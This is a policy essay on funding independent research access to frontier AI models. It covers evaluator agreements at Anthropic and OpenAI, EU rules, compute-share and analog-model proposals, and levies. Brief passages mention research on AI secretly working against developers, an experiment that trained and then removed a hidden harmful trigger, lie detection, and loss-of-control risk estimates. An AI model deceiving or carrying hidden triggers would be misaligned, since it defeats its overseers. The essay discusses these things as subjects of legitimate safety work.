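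The obvious objection is that Anthropic chose Accenture to examine it and is paying for the work. Stanciuc noted that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a deal that Anthropic (2025) announced the previous December, Accenture set up a business group dedicated to Claude and planned to train about 30,000 employees to use it. A damaging evaluation could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its own clients adopt.

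A month after the Accenture announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed the company's conditions for evaluators, including holding no equity in the developer and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole might meet the financial condition, because Anthropic's payments would be a small part of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue, but the team doing the evaluation could depend on those payments much more heavily. A law that only banned evaluators from owning shares in a developer would miss this kind of relationship. The EU's rule on recent contracts would probably bring it to the Commission's attention.

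The October update also announced employee-like access for METR and named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as another evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic was providing six METR staff with equipment and workspace, and could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic pays METR no fee, so METR's donors have to cover the cost of the six staff, which is $2.4 million a year at the $400,000 per person assumed earlier.

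METR's publication rights improved that autumn, though it still wasn't paid. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during the company's review. For a second review two weeks later, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

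In the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. Anthropic let METR publish this mildly unwelcome result, although nobody outside the company can tell how it would respond to a much more damaging one.

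Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR couldn't hold Anthropic to account. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants, and also objected that METR has too few staff. These objections apply to an evaluator that takes no payment, so changing who pays wouldn't answer them. Public or pooled money could pay for more staff, but Anthropic could still revoke METR's access unless a law prevented it.

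### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company published protocols under six headings, including conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but none covers payment, which seems to depend on each assessor's own policy.

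Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms for outside research. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending staff to OpenAI for six weeks from early December to examine the company's own alignment tests. Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI pays for compute and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary desks.

OpenAI also has considerable control over the work. It approves individual staff members and decides each request for further access, although Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The team can use at least one internal-only model but can't publish results about it. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information in the rest of the report. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

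Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has a larger team. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, which is two person-years, or $800,000 at the same assumed rate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms of all four agreements. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI will supply compute and tools for the first stage of the work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable.

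One of Apollo's terms could matter a great deal for a mandate. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. To publish the claim itself, Apollo has to find its own evidence for something it may already have good reason to believe, and someone has to pay for that time.

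METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI is giving METR monitoring records and saved versions of the model, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. METR accepts no money from AI companies, so its donors also pay for the staff who do this work.

OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, is harder to classify. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to analyse OpenAI's models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but helping OpenAI debug its training is a different job from assessing its models as an outsider.

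| Evaluator | Who pays for its work | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Equipment, workspace and internal tools |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Saved model versions and monitoring records |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with no payment from OpenAI | Compute, devices, infrastructure and workspace |

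These agreements fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access, and Transluce itself said the two weren't comparable. Mowshowitz agreed but still welcomed the agreements, because OpenAI had made them voluntarily and the assessors were credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

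### Costs without a regular payer

A university researcher who wants to study her own question about a closed model has few options. A credit grant lets her send prompts, and a foundation may cover her salary. If she needs activations, she has to persuade the developer to build and secure an interface for her, and neither the grant nor the foundation gives the developer much reason to do so. The embedded teams have deeper access to the models, but each works within the scope it negotiated with the company.

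Developers also receive no outside funding for running access programmes. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations had only three partners. At three studies a year, the six-person access team from the earlier example would cost $800,000 per study. Admitting more groups would raise the total cost, and as long as access is voluntary, a developer can keep the programme small.

Small university groups would also need money for security. Funders could include it in their grants, or a developer could provide secure machines, as OpenAI is doing for Transluce. Using the developer's machines costs the researcher less but lets the developer control where she works.

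No one is required to pay for checking a study later. If another team wanted to repeat Transluce's tests in 2028, OpenAI might already have retired the models. The terms that Transluce has published don't require OpenAI to keep them available or set aside money for hosting them.

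## What happens if each developer must pay for access to its own models?

Requiring each developer to pay for access to its own models could fill several of these gaps at once, including the hosting of retired models. The argument for this is that the developer creates the risk, profits from it, knows the most about it and can supply access most cheaply.

### Testing the four premises

The developer decides what to train and when to release it, so it has more control over the risk than anyone else. Customers who connect a model to their own systems and people who misuse it also add to the risk, but lawmakers could not easily make them pay for research.

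Profit is a poor guide to who can pay, because a developer may have billions in revenue and still report a loss while it builds its next model. The Illinois law avoids this problem by basing its threshold on revenue.

The premise that the developer can supply access most cheaply is strongest for closed models. The developer already has the weights, the software to run them and a security team, while any other host would need to get its own copy and secure it. The premise fails for open-weight models, which a university can run without the developer's help.

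The premise about knowledge is harder to assess because a company can choose how much to learn about its own product. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a company that can pay to test its product's risk before selling to customers who can't observe that risk.

A made-up product shows how the model works. It has a million potential customers, who value it at anything from nothing to $100, spread evenly. It costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each buyer $40 of harm. If the company must disclose the result, the test is worth this much to it:

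value of the test = average of π(*h*) − π(average *h*)

Here *h* is the harm that customers expect and π(*h*) is the company's profit per potential customer at the best price, or (100 − *h*)²/400 dollars. The average profit is $17 with the test and $16 without it, so the company gains $1 million from testing. By Polinsky and Shavell's measure, the test is worth $2 million to society because it helps people buy the product when it is safe and avoid it when it isn't. Because the company captures only part of that benefit, it would refuse to pay $1.2 million for the test, even though the test would be worth more than that to society.

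If disclosure is voluntary, the same test is worth at least $4.5 million to the company, because it can advertise a good result and hide a bad one. A law that only requires companies to publish what they find may therefore lead them to test less. Polinsky and Shavell note that this problem would disappear if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies test, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. Outside research is a partial substitute for such regulation, because outsiders can discover things a developer chose not to look for.

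Polinsky and Shavell's model supports more testing than companies would choose, but it doesn't settle who should pay, because a public grant of the same size would buy the same test. The model also assumes that each company sells a different product, so one company's findings don't affect another's sales. But research on one AI model often applies to others. If a team finds a better way to detect lying in one developer's model, every other developer can use it for free, which weakens the case for charging the first developer the whole cost.

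Liability could in principle serve some of the same purposes. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then don't need information about risk, because they expect full compensation, and the company builds the risk into its price. This depends on the company being able to pay, and an AI catastrophe could easily cost more than the developer owns.

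### Smaller developers and customers

The same duty can burden a small developer much more than a large one. The six-person access team from the earlier example costs $2.4 million a year, which is about 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $25 billion and 0.5% for one earning $500 million. A law could reduce the difference by requiring less access from companies with less revenue, but some costs, such as building a secure research interface, aren't much lower for a smaller company.

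Developers may also pass the cost on to customers. In the made-up market above, an extra cost of $1 per sale would raise the most profitable price by 50 cents, so customers and the company would share the cost. Strong competition would shift more of it to customers. A fixed yearly bill wouldn't change the most profitable price, and the company's owners would bear it unless it drove some developers out of the market.

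Even if the largest companies passed the full cost on to customers, their prices would barely rise. If Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens, the 100 research copies from the earlier example would add about 2 cents to that price. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the same requirement would add about 94 cents. The burden on smaller developers is therefore a better objection than the cost to customers, and it mainly concerns how much access each company must provide.

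### What "the developer pays" could mean

A statute that makes the developer pay could impose any of five quite different duties, and the developer could comply with each while giving researchers little.

| Duty | What the developer must provide | How it could comply while giving little |
|---|---|---|
| Free access without limit | As much use as each approved study needs | Approve few studies, or run the service slowly |
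| Free quota | A set number of tokens or GPU-hours | Offer an older model, or tokens that buy only text |
| Access at cost | A service priced without profit | Count overheads and lost sales as costs |
| Minimum share of compute | A percentage of its machines for safety research | Give the whole share to its own staff |
| Cheaper substitute | A small model related to the large one | Release one that lacks the behaviour researchers want to study |

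Free access can't realistically be unlimited. A single team could ask every week to fine-tune all the weights in a trillion-parameter model, and each run would need at least 200 GPUs. If price doesn't limit demand, a committee or a queue has to, and the law has to specify who controls it.

A quota is easier to budget for, but one set in tokens would have the same limits as today's credits. A better quota might provide 35,000 GPU-hours on a named version of the model, with access to its activations. That many GPU-hours is enough to host the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example for three months.

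*Model access for third-parties*, an online post from mid-2026, describes how outsiders can end up with worse access to models than a developer's own staff. The company may never release its best model, or may use it internally for months first. It may add safeguards that block researchers' requests, set high prices or low rate limits, or withhold fine-tuning. Requiring developers to provide free access would address only the high prices.

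Some researchers who replied to the post had already run into safeguards, though it predicted that these would matter little. One wrote that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for research on controlling AI systems. Another reported that Apollo Research couldn't use Anthropic's Fable model without strict filters on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for a pre-release evaluation. A mandate would therefore have to specify the model version and its safeguards as well as the price.

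### Free access under EU rules

The EU already has a version of the free-access duty in its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Signing the code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't sign can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against these models since 2 August 2026.

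Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment before release, and to give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Resources include compute budgets and engineering support, and access can include activations where appropriate. The Code treats at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.

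After release, signatories to the Code must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the chains of thought of both. They can provide this access through an API, on their own premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the weights. The Code doesn't require them to pay the evaluators' salaries.

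The Code protects evaluators in ways that many of the voluntary programmes don't. Signatories can't train their models on the tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding.

Much still depends on what counts as "adequate". The developer writes the criteria for choosing post-release evaluators and could decide that three teams are enough. It can skip outside evaluation before release if it searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but doing so may cost less than hosting a team.

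Models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one are also exempt. To qualify, a model can't score materially higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to think it riskier. A major new release would probably fail this test, so the exemption mostly spares developers from paying for access to cheaper or smaller versions.

To make the standard more concrete, Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might suit a minor update, grey-box access a large jump in capability, and white-box access a step change or a case where the decision to release depends on the results. The standard also needs a minimum evaluation time. They report that in 2025 Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most about a quarter of the period in the Code.

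Some companies resisted even the general wording. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, objected that the draft's provisions on evaluators' time, compute and engineering support went far beyond existing norms. It argued instead for research after release and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). The final Code still requires "adequate" compute budgets and engineering support. Smaller companies can ask the AI Office for help in meeting both duties, but the Code doesn't guarantee they will get it.

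The Digital Services Act has a better answer to who chooses the researchers. Under Article 40 and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), very large platforms and search engines must share data with researchers whom a regulator has vetted. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, explains the process for platforms established in Ireland in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. A researcher applies to the regulator, which grants vetted status and sends the platform a reasoned request on her behalf. Her project must help the public understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures against them, and she must publish the results free of charge.

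The platform has to provide the data but doesn't choose who receives it. An AI law that copied this procedure could stop a developer from favouring friendly researchers. The regulator would also need to decide how many GPU-hours each project gets, since the developer couldn't estimate its costs well from approval alone.

### Access at cost, and paying for the reviewer

A draft amendment to Germany's former Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), published by the European Commission, would instead let social networks recover a reasonable part of their costs from researchers who request information. Researchers could ask how a network's software detects content for removal and how users spread and reacted to posts that drew complaints. The charge must not seriously hinder researchers from using this right, and would normally be capped at €5,000. A court could estimate the amount under a rule of German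 civil procedure.

Under this cap, the researcher pays the full cost of a small request but only a small part of a large one, and the network pays the rest. The lying study that used log-probabilities cost about $5, so a developer could recover all of it. The interpretability study cost about $208,000, of which the researcher would pay only a few per cent. A developer would therefore have a strong incentive to use the clause allowing higher charges in exceptional cases, and nearly every study that needs deep access might seem exceptional compared with a request for social media data. An AI law would need a cap for each type of access.

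Without a cap, "cost" could mean several things. Three months of hosting for that study cost $118,000 at rental prices. If the developer could have earned five times as much by serving customers, and the law let it charge for lost sales, the bill would be $590,000. Tying the charge to rental prices would prevent this, although the parties could still dispute the charge for staff time.

*Model access for third-parties* argues that access at cost might be enough, because philanthropists could spend billions of dollars on compute and invest in advance to hedge against rising prices. That argument mainly concerns using AI models as research workers. A reply to the post pointed out that people who study the models need other things, especially fine-tuning and access to internals. Those services have high fixed costs, and at-cost pricing would make the first few research groups pay most of those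 costs unless the developer had to spread them over many years.

British financial regulation goes further and makes the company pay for the reviewer as well. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to obtain a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or consultant. Either the firm hires someone the regulator has nominated or approved, or the regulator appoints the reviewer and charges the firm. In both cases the regulator decides what the report must cover, so the firm can't save money by choosing an easier question. A reviewer the firm hires may still want to please it, though.

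This would suit an AI regulator that suspected a particular problem, for example that a developer's safeguards didn't work as described. It would do little for independent researchers, because the regulator would choose the question. A developer that received few such orders could also spend almost nothing on outside scrutiny in most years.

### A minimum share of compute

A duty set as a share of compute grows with the company and doesn't require anyone to price each study. The most developed proposal of this kind is in *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group wants to slow the development of the most capable models so that safety work can keep up, and outside access is only a small part of its plan.

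Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for transparent safety research. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, which makes models more powerful. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked. It is confident that aggressive limits would be justified by the time AI can fully automate software engineering.

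Regulators would have trouble telling safety research from capability research, since many experiments serve both. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the results and, with limited exceptions, the code from all work done with the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors working inside the company would check the records and rule on requests to withhold material.

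The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this could backfire. A company that feared revealing how its best models work might run its published experiments on less relevant code. It could also get around the limits on capability research by having an outside firm generate training data for it, so the plan would ban purchases of AI-generated data.

The plan's main weakness for outside researchers is that it lets a company meet the safety minimum either by donating compute to outside nonprofits or by doing all the research itself. Even donated compute wouldn't by itself let a group study the inside of a closed model.

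A law could reserve part of the safety share for outsiders and require the developer to run its current model for them. A small part would be enough. Suppose a developer has computing power equal to one million H100s. A 5% safety share would be 50,000 GPUs, and 1% of that share, 500 GPUs, could host 31 copies of a trillion-parameter model.

### Customers or capability research?

Raising the share of compute used for safety by several percentage points means taking compute from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research, based on how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe per unit of service that customers lose.

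The model has one developer, which divides its compute between capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*):

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1

It begins with 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and its total compute *K* doubles every six months. In the baseline, three relationships determine the results:

speed of capability research ∝ √(*xK*)

speed of safety learning ∝ ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)

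value of services to customers ∝ √(*iK*)

More capable models also speed up research and give customers better service. Safety knowledge *S* multiplies the danger at every later moment by *e*^(−*S*), so learning earlier reduces the danger for longer. If the dangers over the whole period add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

At the initial shares, the developer takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, and has a 75% probability of losing control of its systems. Gan took these figures from an example by the AI Futures Project, and they are judgements about a scenario rather than measurements. The regulator tries to reduce this probability while limiting the delay to 12 months and customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would have received in those 18 months.

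If all the extra compute comes from the customer share, an 11.5% loss in the value of services allows that share to fall from 45% to 35.2% (45% × 0.885²), because the value depends on the square root of the share. The safety share then rises from 5% to 14.8%, which speeds up safety research by 36% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

Timing also matters. In the best schedule Gan tested for customer funding, the developer starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and returns to 5% halfway through the capability gains. This cuts the probability to 51% at the same cost to customers. If the starting probability is 25%, a similar schedule cuts it to 14%.

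Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will eventually free up. Halving capability research's share of compute would delay the finish by only 4.1 months, because the developer's total compute keeps growing and it would have more machines by the time it reached the later stages.

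The better source of extra safety compute depends on how much compute customers could use once the developer no longer needs any for capability research. Gan finds that if they could use more than 63.5% of the total, the extra should come from compute that serves customers. Otherwise, some should also come from capability research.

| Customer share after capability research ends | Hazard cut per unit of service lost, taking compute from customers | Hazard cut per unit of service lost, taking it from capability research |
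|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

Customers lose something in both rows, either services right away or later improvements. So even if the developer is required to pay, the burden may fall largely on the people who use its models. However, Gan's model has no prices and doesn't show who would lose money.

If capability research starts with more than about 64% of a developer's compute, it becomes the cheaper source even if customers could use all the compute it released. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, did not go to serving paying customers. These shares include free users and internal use, so research alone may have been below 64%. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research in 2025. The same rule could therefore justify taking compute from different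 sources at different companies.

A larger safety programme also shifts the answer towards capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more. The threshold rises from 63.5% to 106.5% when the permitted loss of services triples to 34.5%. Above 100%, capability research is always the cheaper source. The answer also shifts towards capability research if customers benefit less from each extra unit of compute. Short-run estimates of token demand suggest that they do, although customers may respond differently over several years.

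Gan assumes that the danger ends when the developer reaches its final level of capability, and that a regulator can enforce the shares. Both assumptions matter especially for a mandate. When safety research doesn't also advance capability, fixing the shares before anyone knows how productive the research will be adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk at the baseline budget. When it does advance capability, fixing them early can add up to 5.9 points. The publication rule in the AI Futures Project's plan would reduce the incentive to exploit this overlap between safety and capability research, but some safety discoveries would still make models more capable.

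Gan also treats all safety compute as equally useful, whoever controls it. A legislature therefore can't use the model to decide how much of the share should go to outsiders, who may ask questions that a company's own staff would avoid.

### Small models in place of large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring each developer to publish a small "analog" of every frontier model it releases. This would not require hosting the large model. The developer would train the analog on the same data as the large model, then use distillation, which means training it to imitate the large model's outputs. The analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters as the original, and the developer would have to publish its weights within one to three months of deploying the large model.

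Upadhyay and colleagues estimate a cost of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion parameters.

| Step | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Storing and distributing the weights for three years | None | $1,813 |

They used Amazon's price of $12.29 per GPU-hour. At the August 2026 median price for an H100, the total would be only about $27,000. But the number of hours looks much too low. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so at the speed assumed earlier, 5,700 GPU-hours would cover about 170 billion tokens. If the frontier model had trained on 15 trillion tokens and the analog had to use the same data, training the analog would take about 500,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.7 million.

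That is still less than 4% of the cost of hosting 100 research copies of a trillion-parameter model for a year. The savings for researchers would be larger. At one byte per parameter, the analog takes 8 GB and fits on a single GPU, which rents for about $2,500 a month. A university group could change every weight, keep its own copy for later comparison and publish without asking the developer.

The proposal depends on findings carrying over from small models to large ones, and some evidence suggests that they do. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour into a model with half a billion parameters, then found a change to its activations that nearly eliminated the behaviour. When they translated the change for two larger models, one with a different architecture, it cut the trigger's success rate in those models from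 about 100% to under 5%. In another experiment, changes found in models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had much the same effects in one with 8 billion.

The larger model in these tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas under the proposed limits a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite work showing that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent individual words in similar ways, but that work doesn't establish that complex behaviours such as deception carry over too. All four work at Martian, an AI company.

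A small model is especially poor evidence about abilities that appear only in large ones. The frontier model may be able to plan a cyberattack even if the analog can't. In the lying study, the analog may give a false answer because it lacks information that the large model has, or answer honestly because it is too weak to keep up a deception. A researcher could use the analog to develop a lie detector cheaply, but would have to test the detector on the large model before trusting it there.

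Evaluators also need the real system, rather than an analog, to learn whether the filters and monitoring around the commercial product work and how the large model behaves when it works independently for days.

The developer would also control how closely the analog resembled the original. The proposal requires a security check that the small model doesn't help people misuse the large one, and the developer would give the analog its own safety training. Either step could remove the behaviour that researchers most wanted to study, even if the developer acted in good faith. An auditor would have to run the same tests on both models to find out, so the law would still need to provide for some access to the large one.

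## How would a levy on AI companies work?

Under a levy, every company in a defined class pays an amount set by a formula, regardless of how much researchers study its models. The money can fund research on any of these companies' models. This suits research that is useful across the industry, such as building a better lie detector for AI models, because the competitors that benefit will have helped pay for it.

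The law can calculate the charge in two ways:

charge = rate × the company's base

charge = total budget × (the company's base ÷ all companies' bases)

A levy is calculated from a base, which is whatever the law measures, such as revenue. With a fixed rate, the levy's income rises and falls with the industry. With a fixed budget, the regulator works out how much it needs and divides that amount among the companies. The choice of base largely determines who pays under both designs.

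### Who pays, and on what base

Building and selling a frontier model can involve a developer, a cloud company that rents out machines, and other businesses that put the model in their products. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers all of them as possible taxpayers, and warns that taxing a data centre's electricity or water could push companies to move computing abroad. For research access, the developer is the obvious payer because it holds the weights. Charging the cloud company too would raise more money, but could tax the same machines twice, once when the cloud company buys them and again when the developer rents them.

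A levy based on profit would miss some of the leading developers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and therefore pay no federal corporate income tax.

Revenue is harder to hide, since companies report it to investors and auditors check it, but a large company can still attribute its AI revenue to other products. Google, for example, could sell its Gemini models in a bundle with storage and email and attribute little of the price to AI. Taxing total revenue would prevent this, but it would also tax revenue unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's grocery sales. And a developer that gives its model weights away, or keeps its best model for internal use, has no sales of that model to tax.

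Some American proposals would tax tokens instead. A developer could owe less by changing the software that splits text into tokens so that the same sentence produces fewer of them. An interviewee in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* doubted that anyone could define a token. Representative Greg Casar said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* that his bill would measure both tokens and AI revenue to stop companies from gaming the definition.

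Capital spending is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. If the levy were based on capital spending, developers that rent their computing would pay little, and the charge would fall mostly on the cloud companies that serve them. The cloud companies might pass it on in their prices, but they wouldn't have to. A law could fix this by counting everything a developer spends on compute, whether owned or rented.

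Several laws already define frontier models by training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that regulators can estimate it before a developer builds the model, and that companies running the data centres may be able to verify it. But developers are shifting compute from training to running their models, and the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer could also train a model on another model's outputs and leave the first model's training out of its levy return.

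The training costs a levy would be charged on are also smaller than they look. At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million GPU-hours and costs $235 million. A 0.05% levy on that run would raise $117,000, almost exactly the cost of hosting a single trillion-parameter model for three months.

A flat charge per model would be the simplest levy to administer but probably the worst for research. A developer could avoid paying again by calling each new release a version of an old model. Developers would also have a reason to publish fewer small models, which are the ones universities can afford to run.

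A levy based on both AI revenue and total spending on compute would probably leave the fewest gaps. The law could charge whichever measure produced the larger bill, so a developer that sells little but trains a great deal would still pay. The levy should also apply only to the amount above the threshold. If a 0.1% levy applied to all revenue once a company passed $500 million, the dollar that took it past the threshold would trigger a bill of $500,000.

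### Collecting the money

Tax authorities are well placed to collect a levy because, as Faivre and Cen note, companies already know how to file and pay taxes and governments know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can also pass tax legislation through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate rules generally exclude provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental, so Congress could probably pass a levy this way but would need a separate law to make developers give researchers access to their models.

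Kalkar and colleagues would have a fund administrator run the levy, with its own governance, under the body that licenses independent verification organisations. Companies would pay in advance, and the law would set rules for reserves, unpaid bills, unused money and insolvency. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees.

The fee in this plan would depend on the expected work, based on factors such as the number of model families and major changes and the access evaluators need. Each company's bill would therefore match the cost it causes. But a developer would have a reason to argue that evaluators need less access, because that would reduce its bill. A charge based on revenue would avoid this problem.

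### New York's charge on large developers

New York has enacted a levy on frontier developers. Section 1428 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The state's Department of Financial Services will charge them "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the Act. A developer that doesn't pay may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the new oversight office can impose a penalty equal to the unpaid amount.

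The money can pay only for administering the obligations in the Act. These include publishing safety frameworks, reporting serious incidents and sending the office summaries of risks from internal use. The office may also write rules and, from 2028, must send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. None of this involves letting an outsider examine a model, so the money cannot fund grants for outside research or the compute that researchers would need.

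The office could probably hire an expert to help it understand an incident report. It might even commission a small study for its annual report, which can cover anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. But that research would address the office's own questions, and the Act gives the office no power to obtain a model for it.

The Act doesn't define "pro rata" either. If the office costs $5 million a year and eight developers qualify, equal shares would be $625,000 each. That is 0.125% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.0025% for one earning $25 billion. If shares were proportional to revenue, every developer would pay the same percentage. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the department has broad power to write rules under the Act, so the department could presumably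 set the formula.

### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's experience with online platforms suggests that the department should settle the formula early. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges very large platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. It divides its estimated costs equally among the services, then adjusts each share for the service's number of users in the EU. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income.

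Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) concerned the Commission's use of data from outside firms to count users. SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission’s decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) explains that the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should have set the counting method in a delegated act, a type of general regulation. The court kept the fees in force temporarily, giving the Commission a chance to correct its mistake.

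According to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026), Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat have also objected to how the Commission calculates profit across a whole corporate group. By March 2026 there were eleven court cases, but every provider still paid its 2025 fee on time.

The European Commission levied €54.8 million in 2025, an average of about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services then designated, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). It had collected €58.2 million in 2024 to cover its work in 2025, but spent only €42.6 million, mainly because it hired staff later and spent less on operations than planned. It will take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A new AI research fund could easily also collect money faster than it can spend it well.

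The fee pays for supervision, and very little of it supports researchers, who have to find their own funding. In 2025 the Commission spent €10,000 of it on preparatory work for researchers' access to platform data. A €3.7 million IT agreement also covered the portal for data requests, along with several other systems.

If a legislature copied the cap for AI, a developer losing billions of dollars a year would pay nothing, because a company with no profit has a cap of zero. Its profitable competitors would then have to cover its share, or the regulator would have to manage with less money.

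### A 0.05% charge on capital spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) applies the same percentage to a much larger base. It suggests that leading companies put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund for independent assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, would provide the initial funding. The fund would be voluntary, but a law could make the same formula compulsory.

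In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put leading AI companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion. A levy of 0.05% of that spending would have been between $9.5 million and $50 million per company, which they noted was roughly in line with the average audit fee for a company in the S&P 500.

Spending has grown enormously since then. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the forecasts that four companies had given by the end of October:

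| Company | Capital spending in 2026 | Charge at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $97.5–102.5 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $67.5–72.5 million |
| Total | $720–740 billion | $360–370 million |

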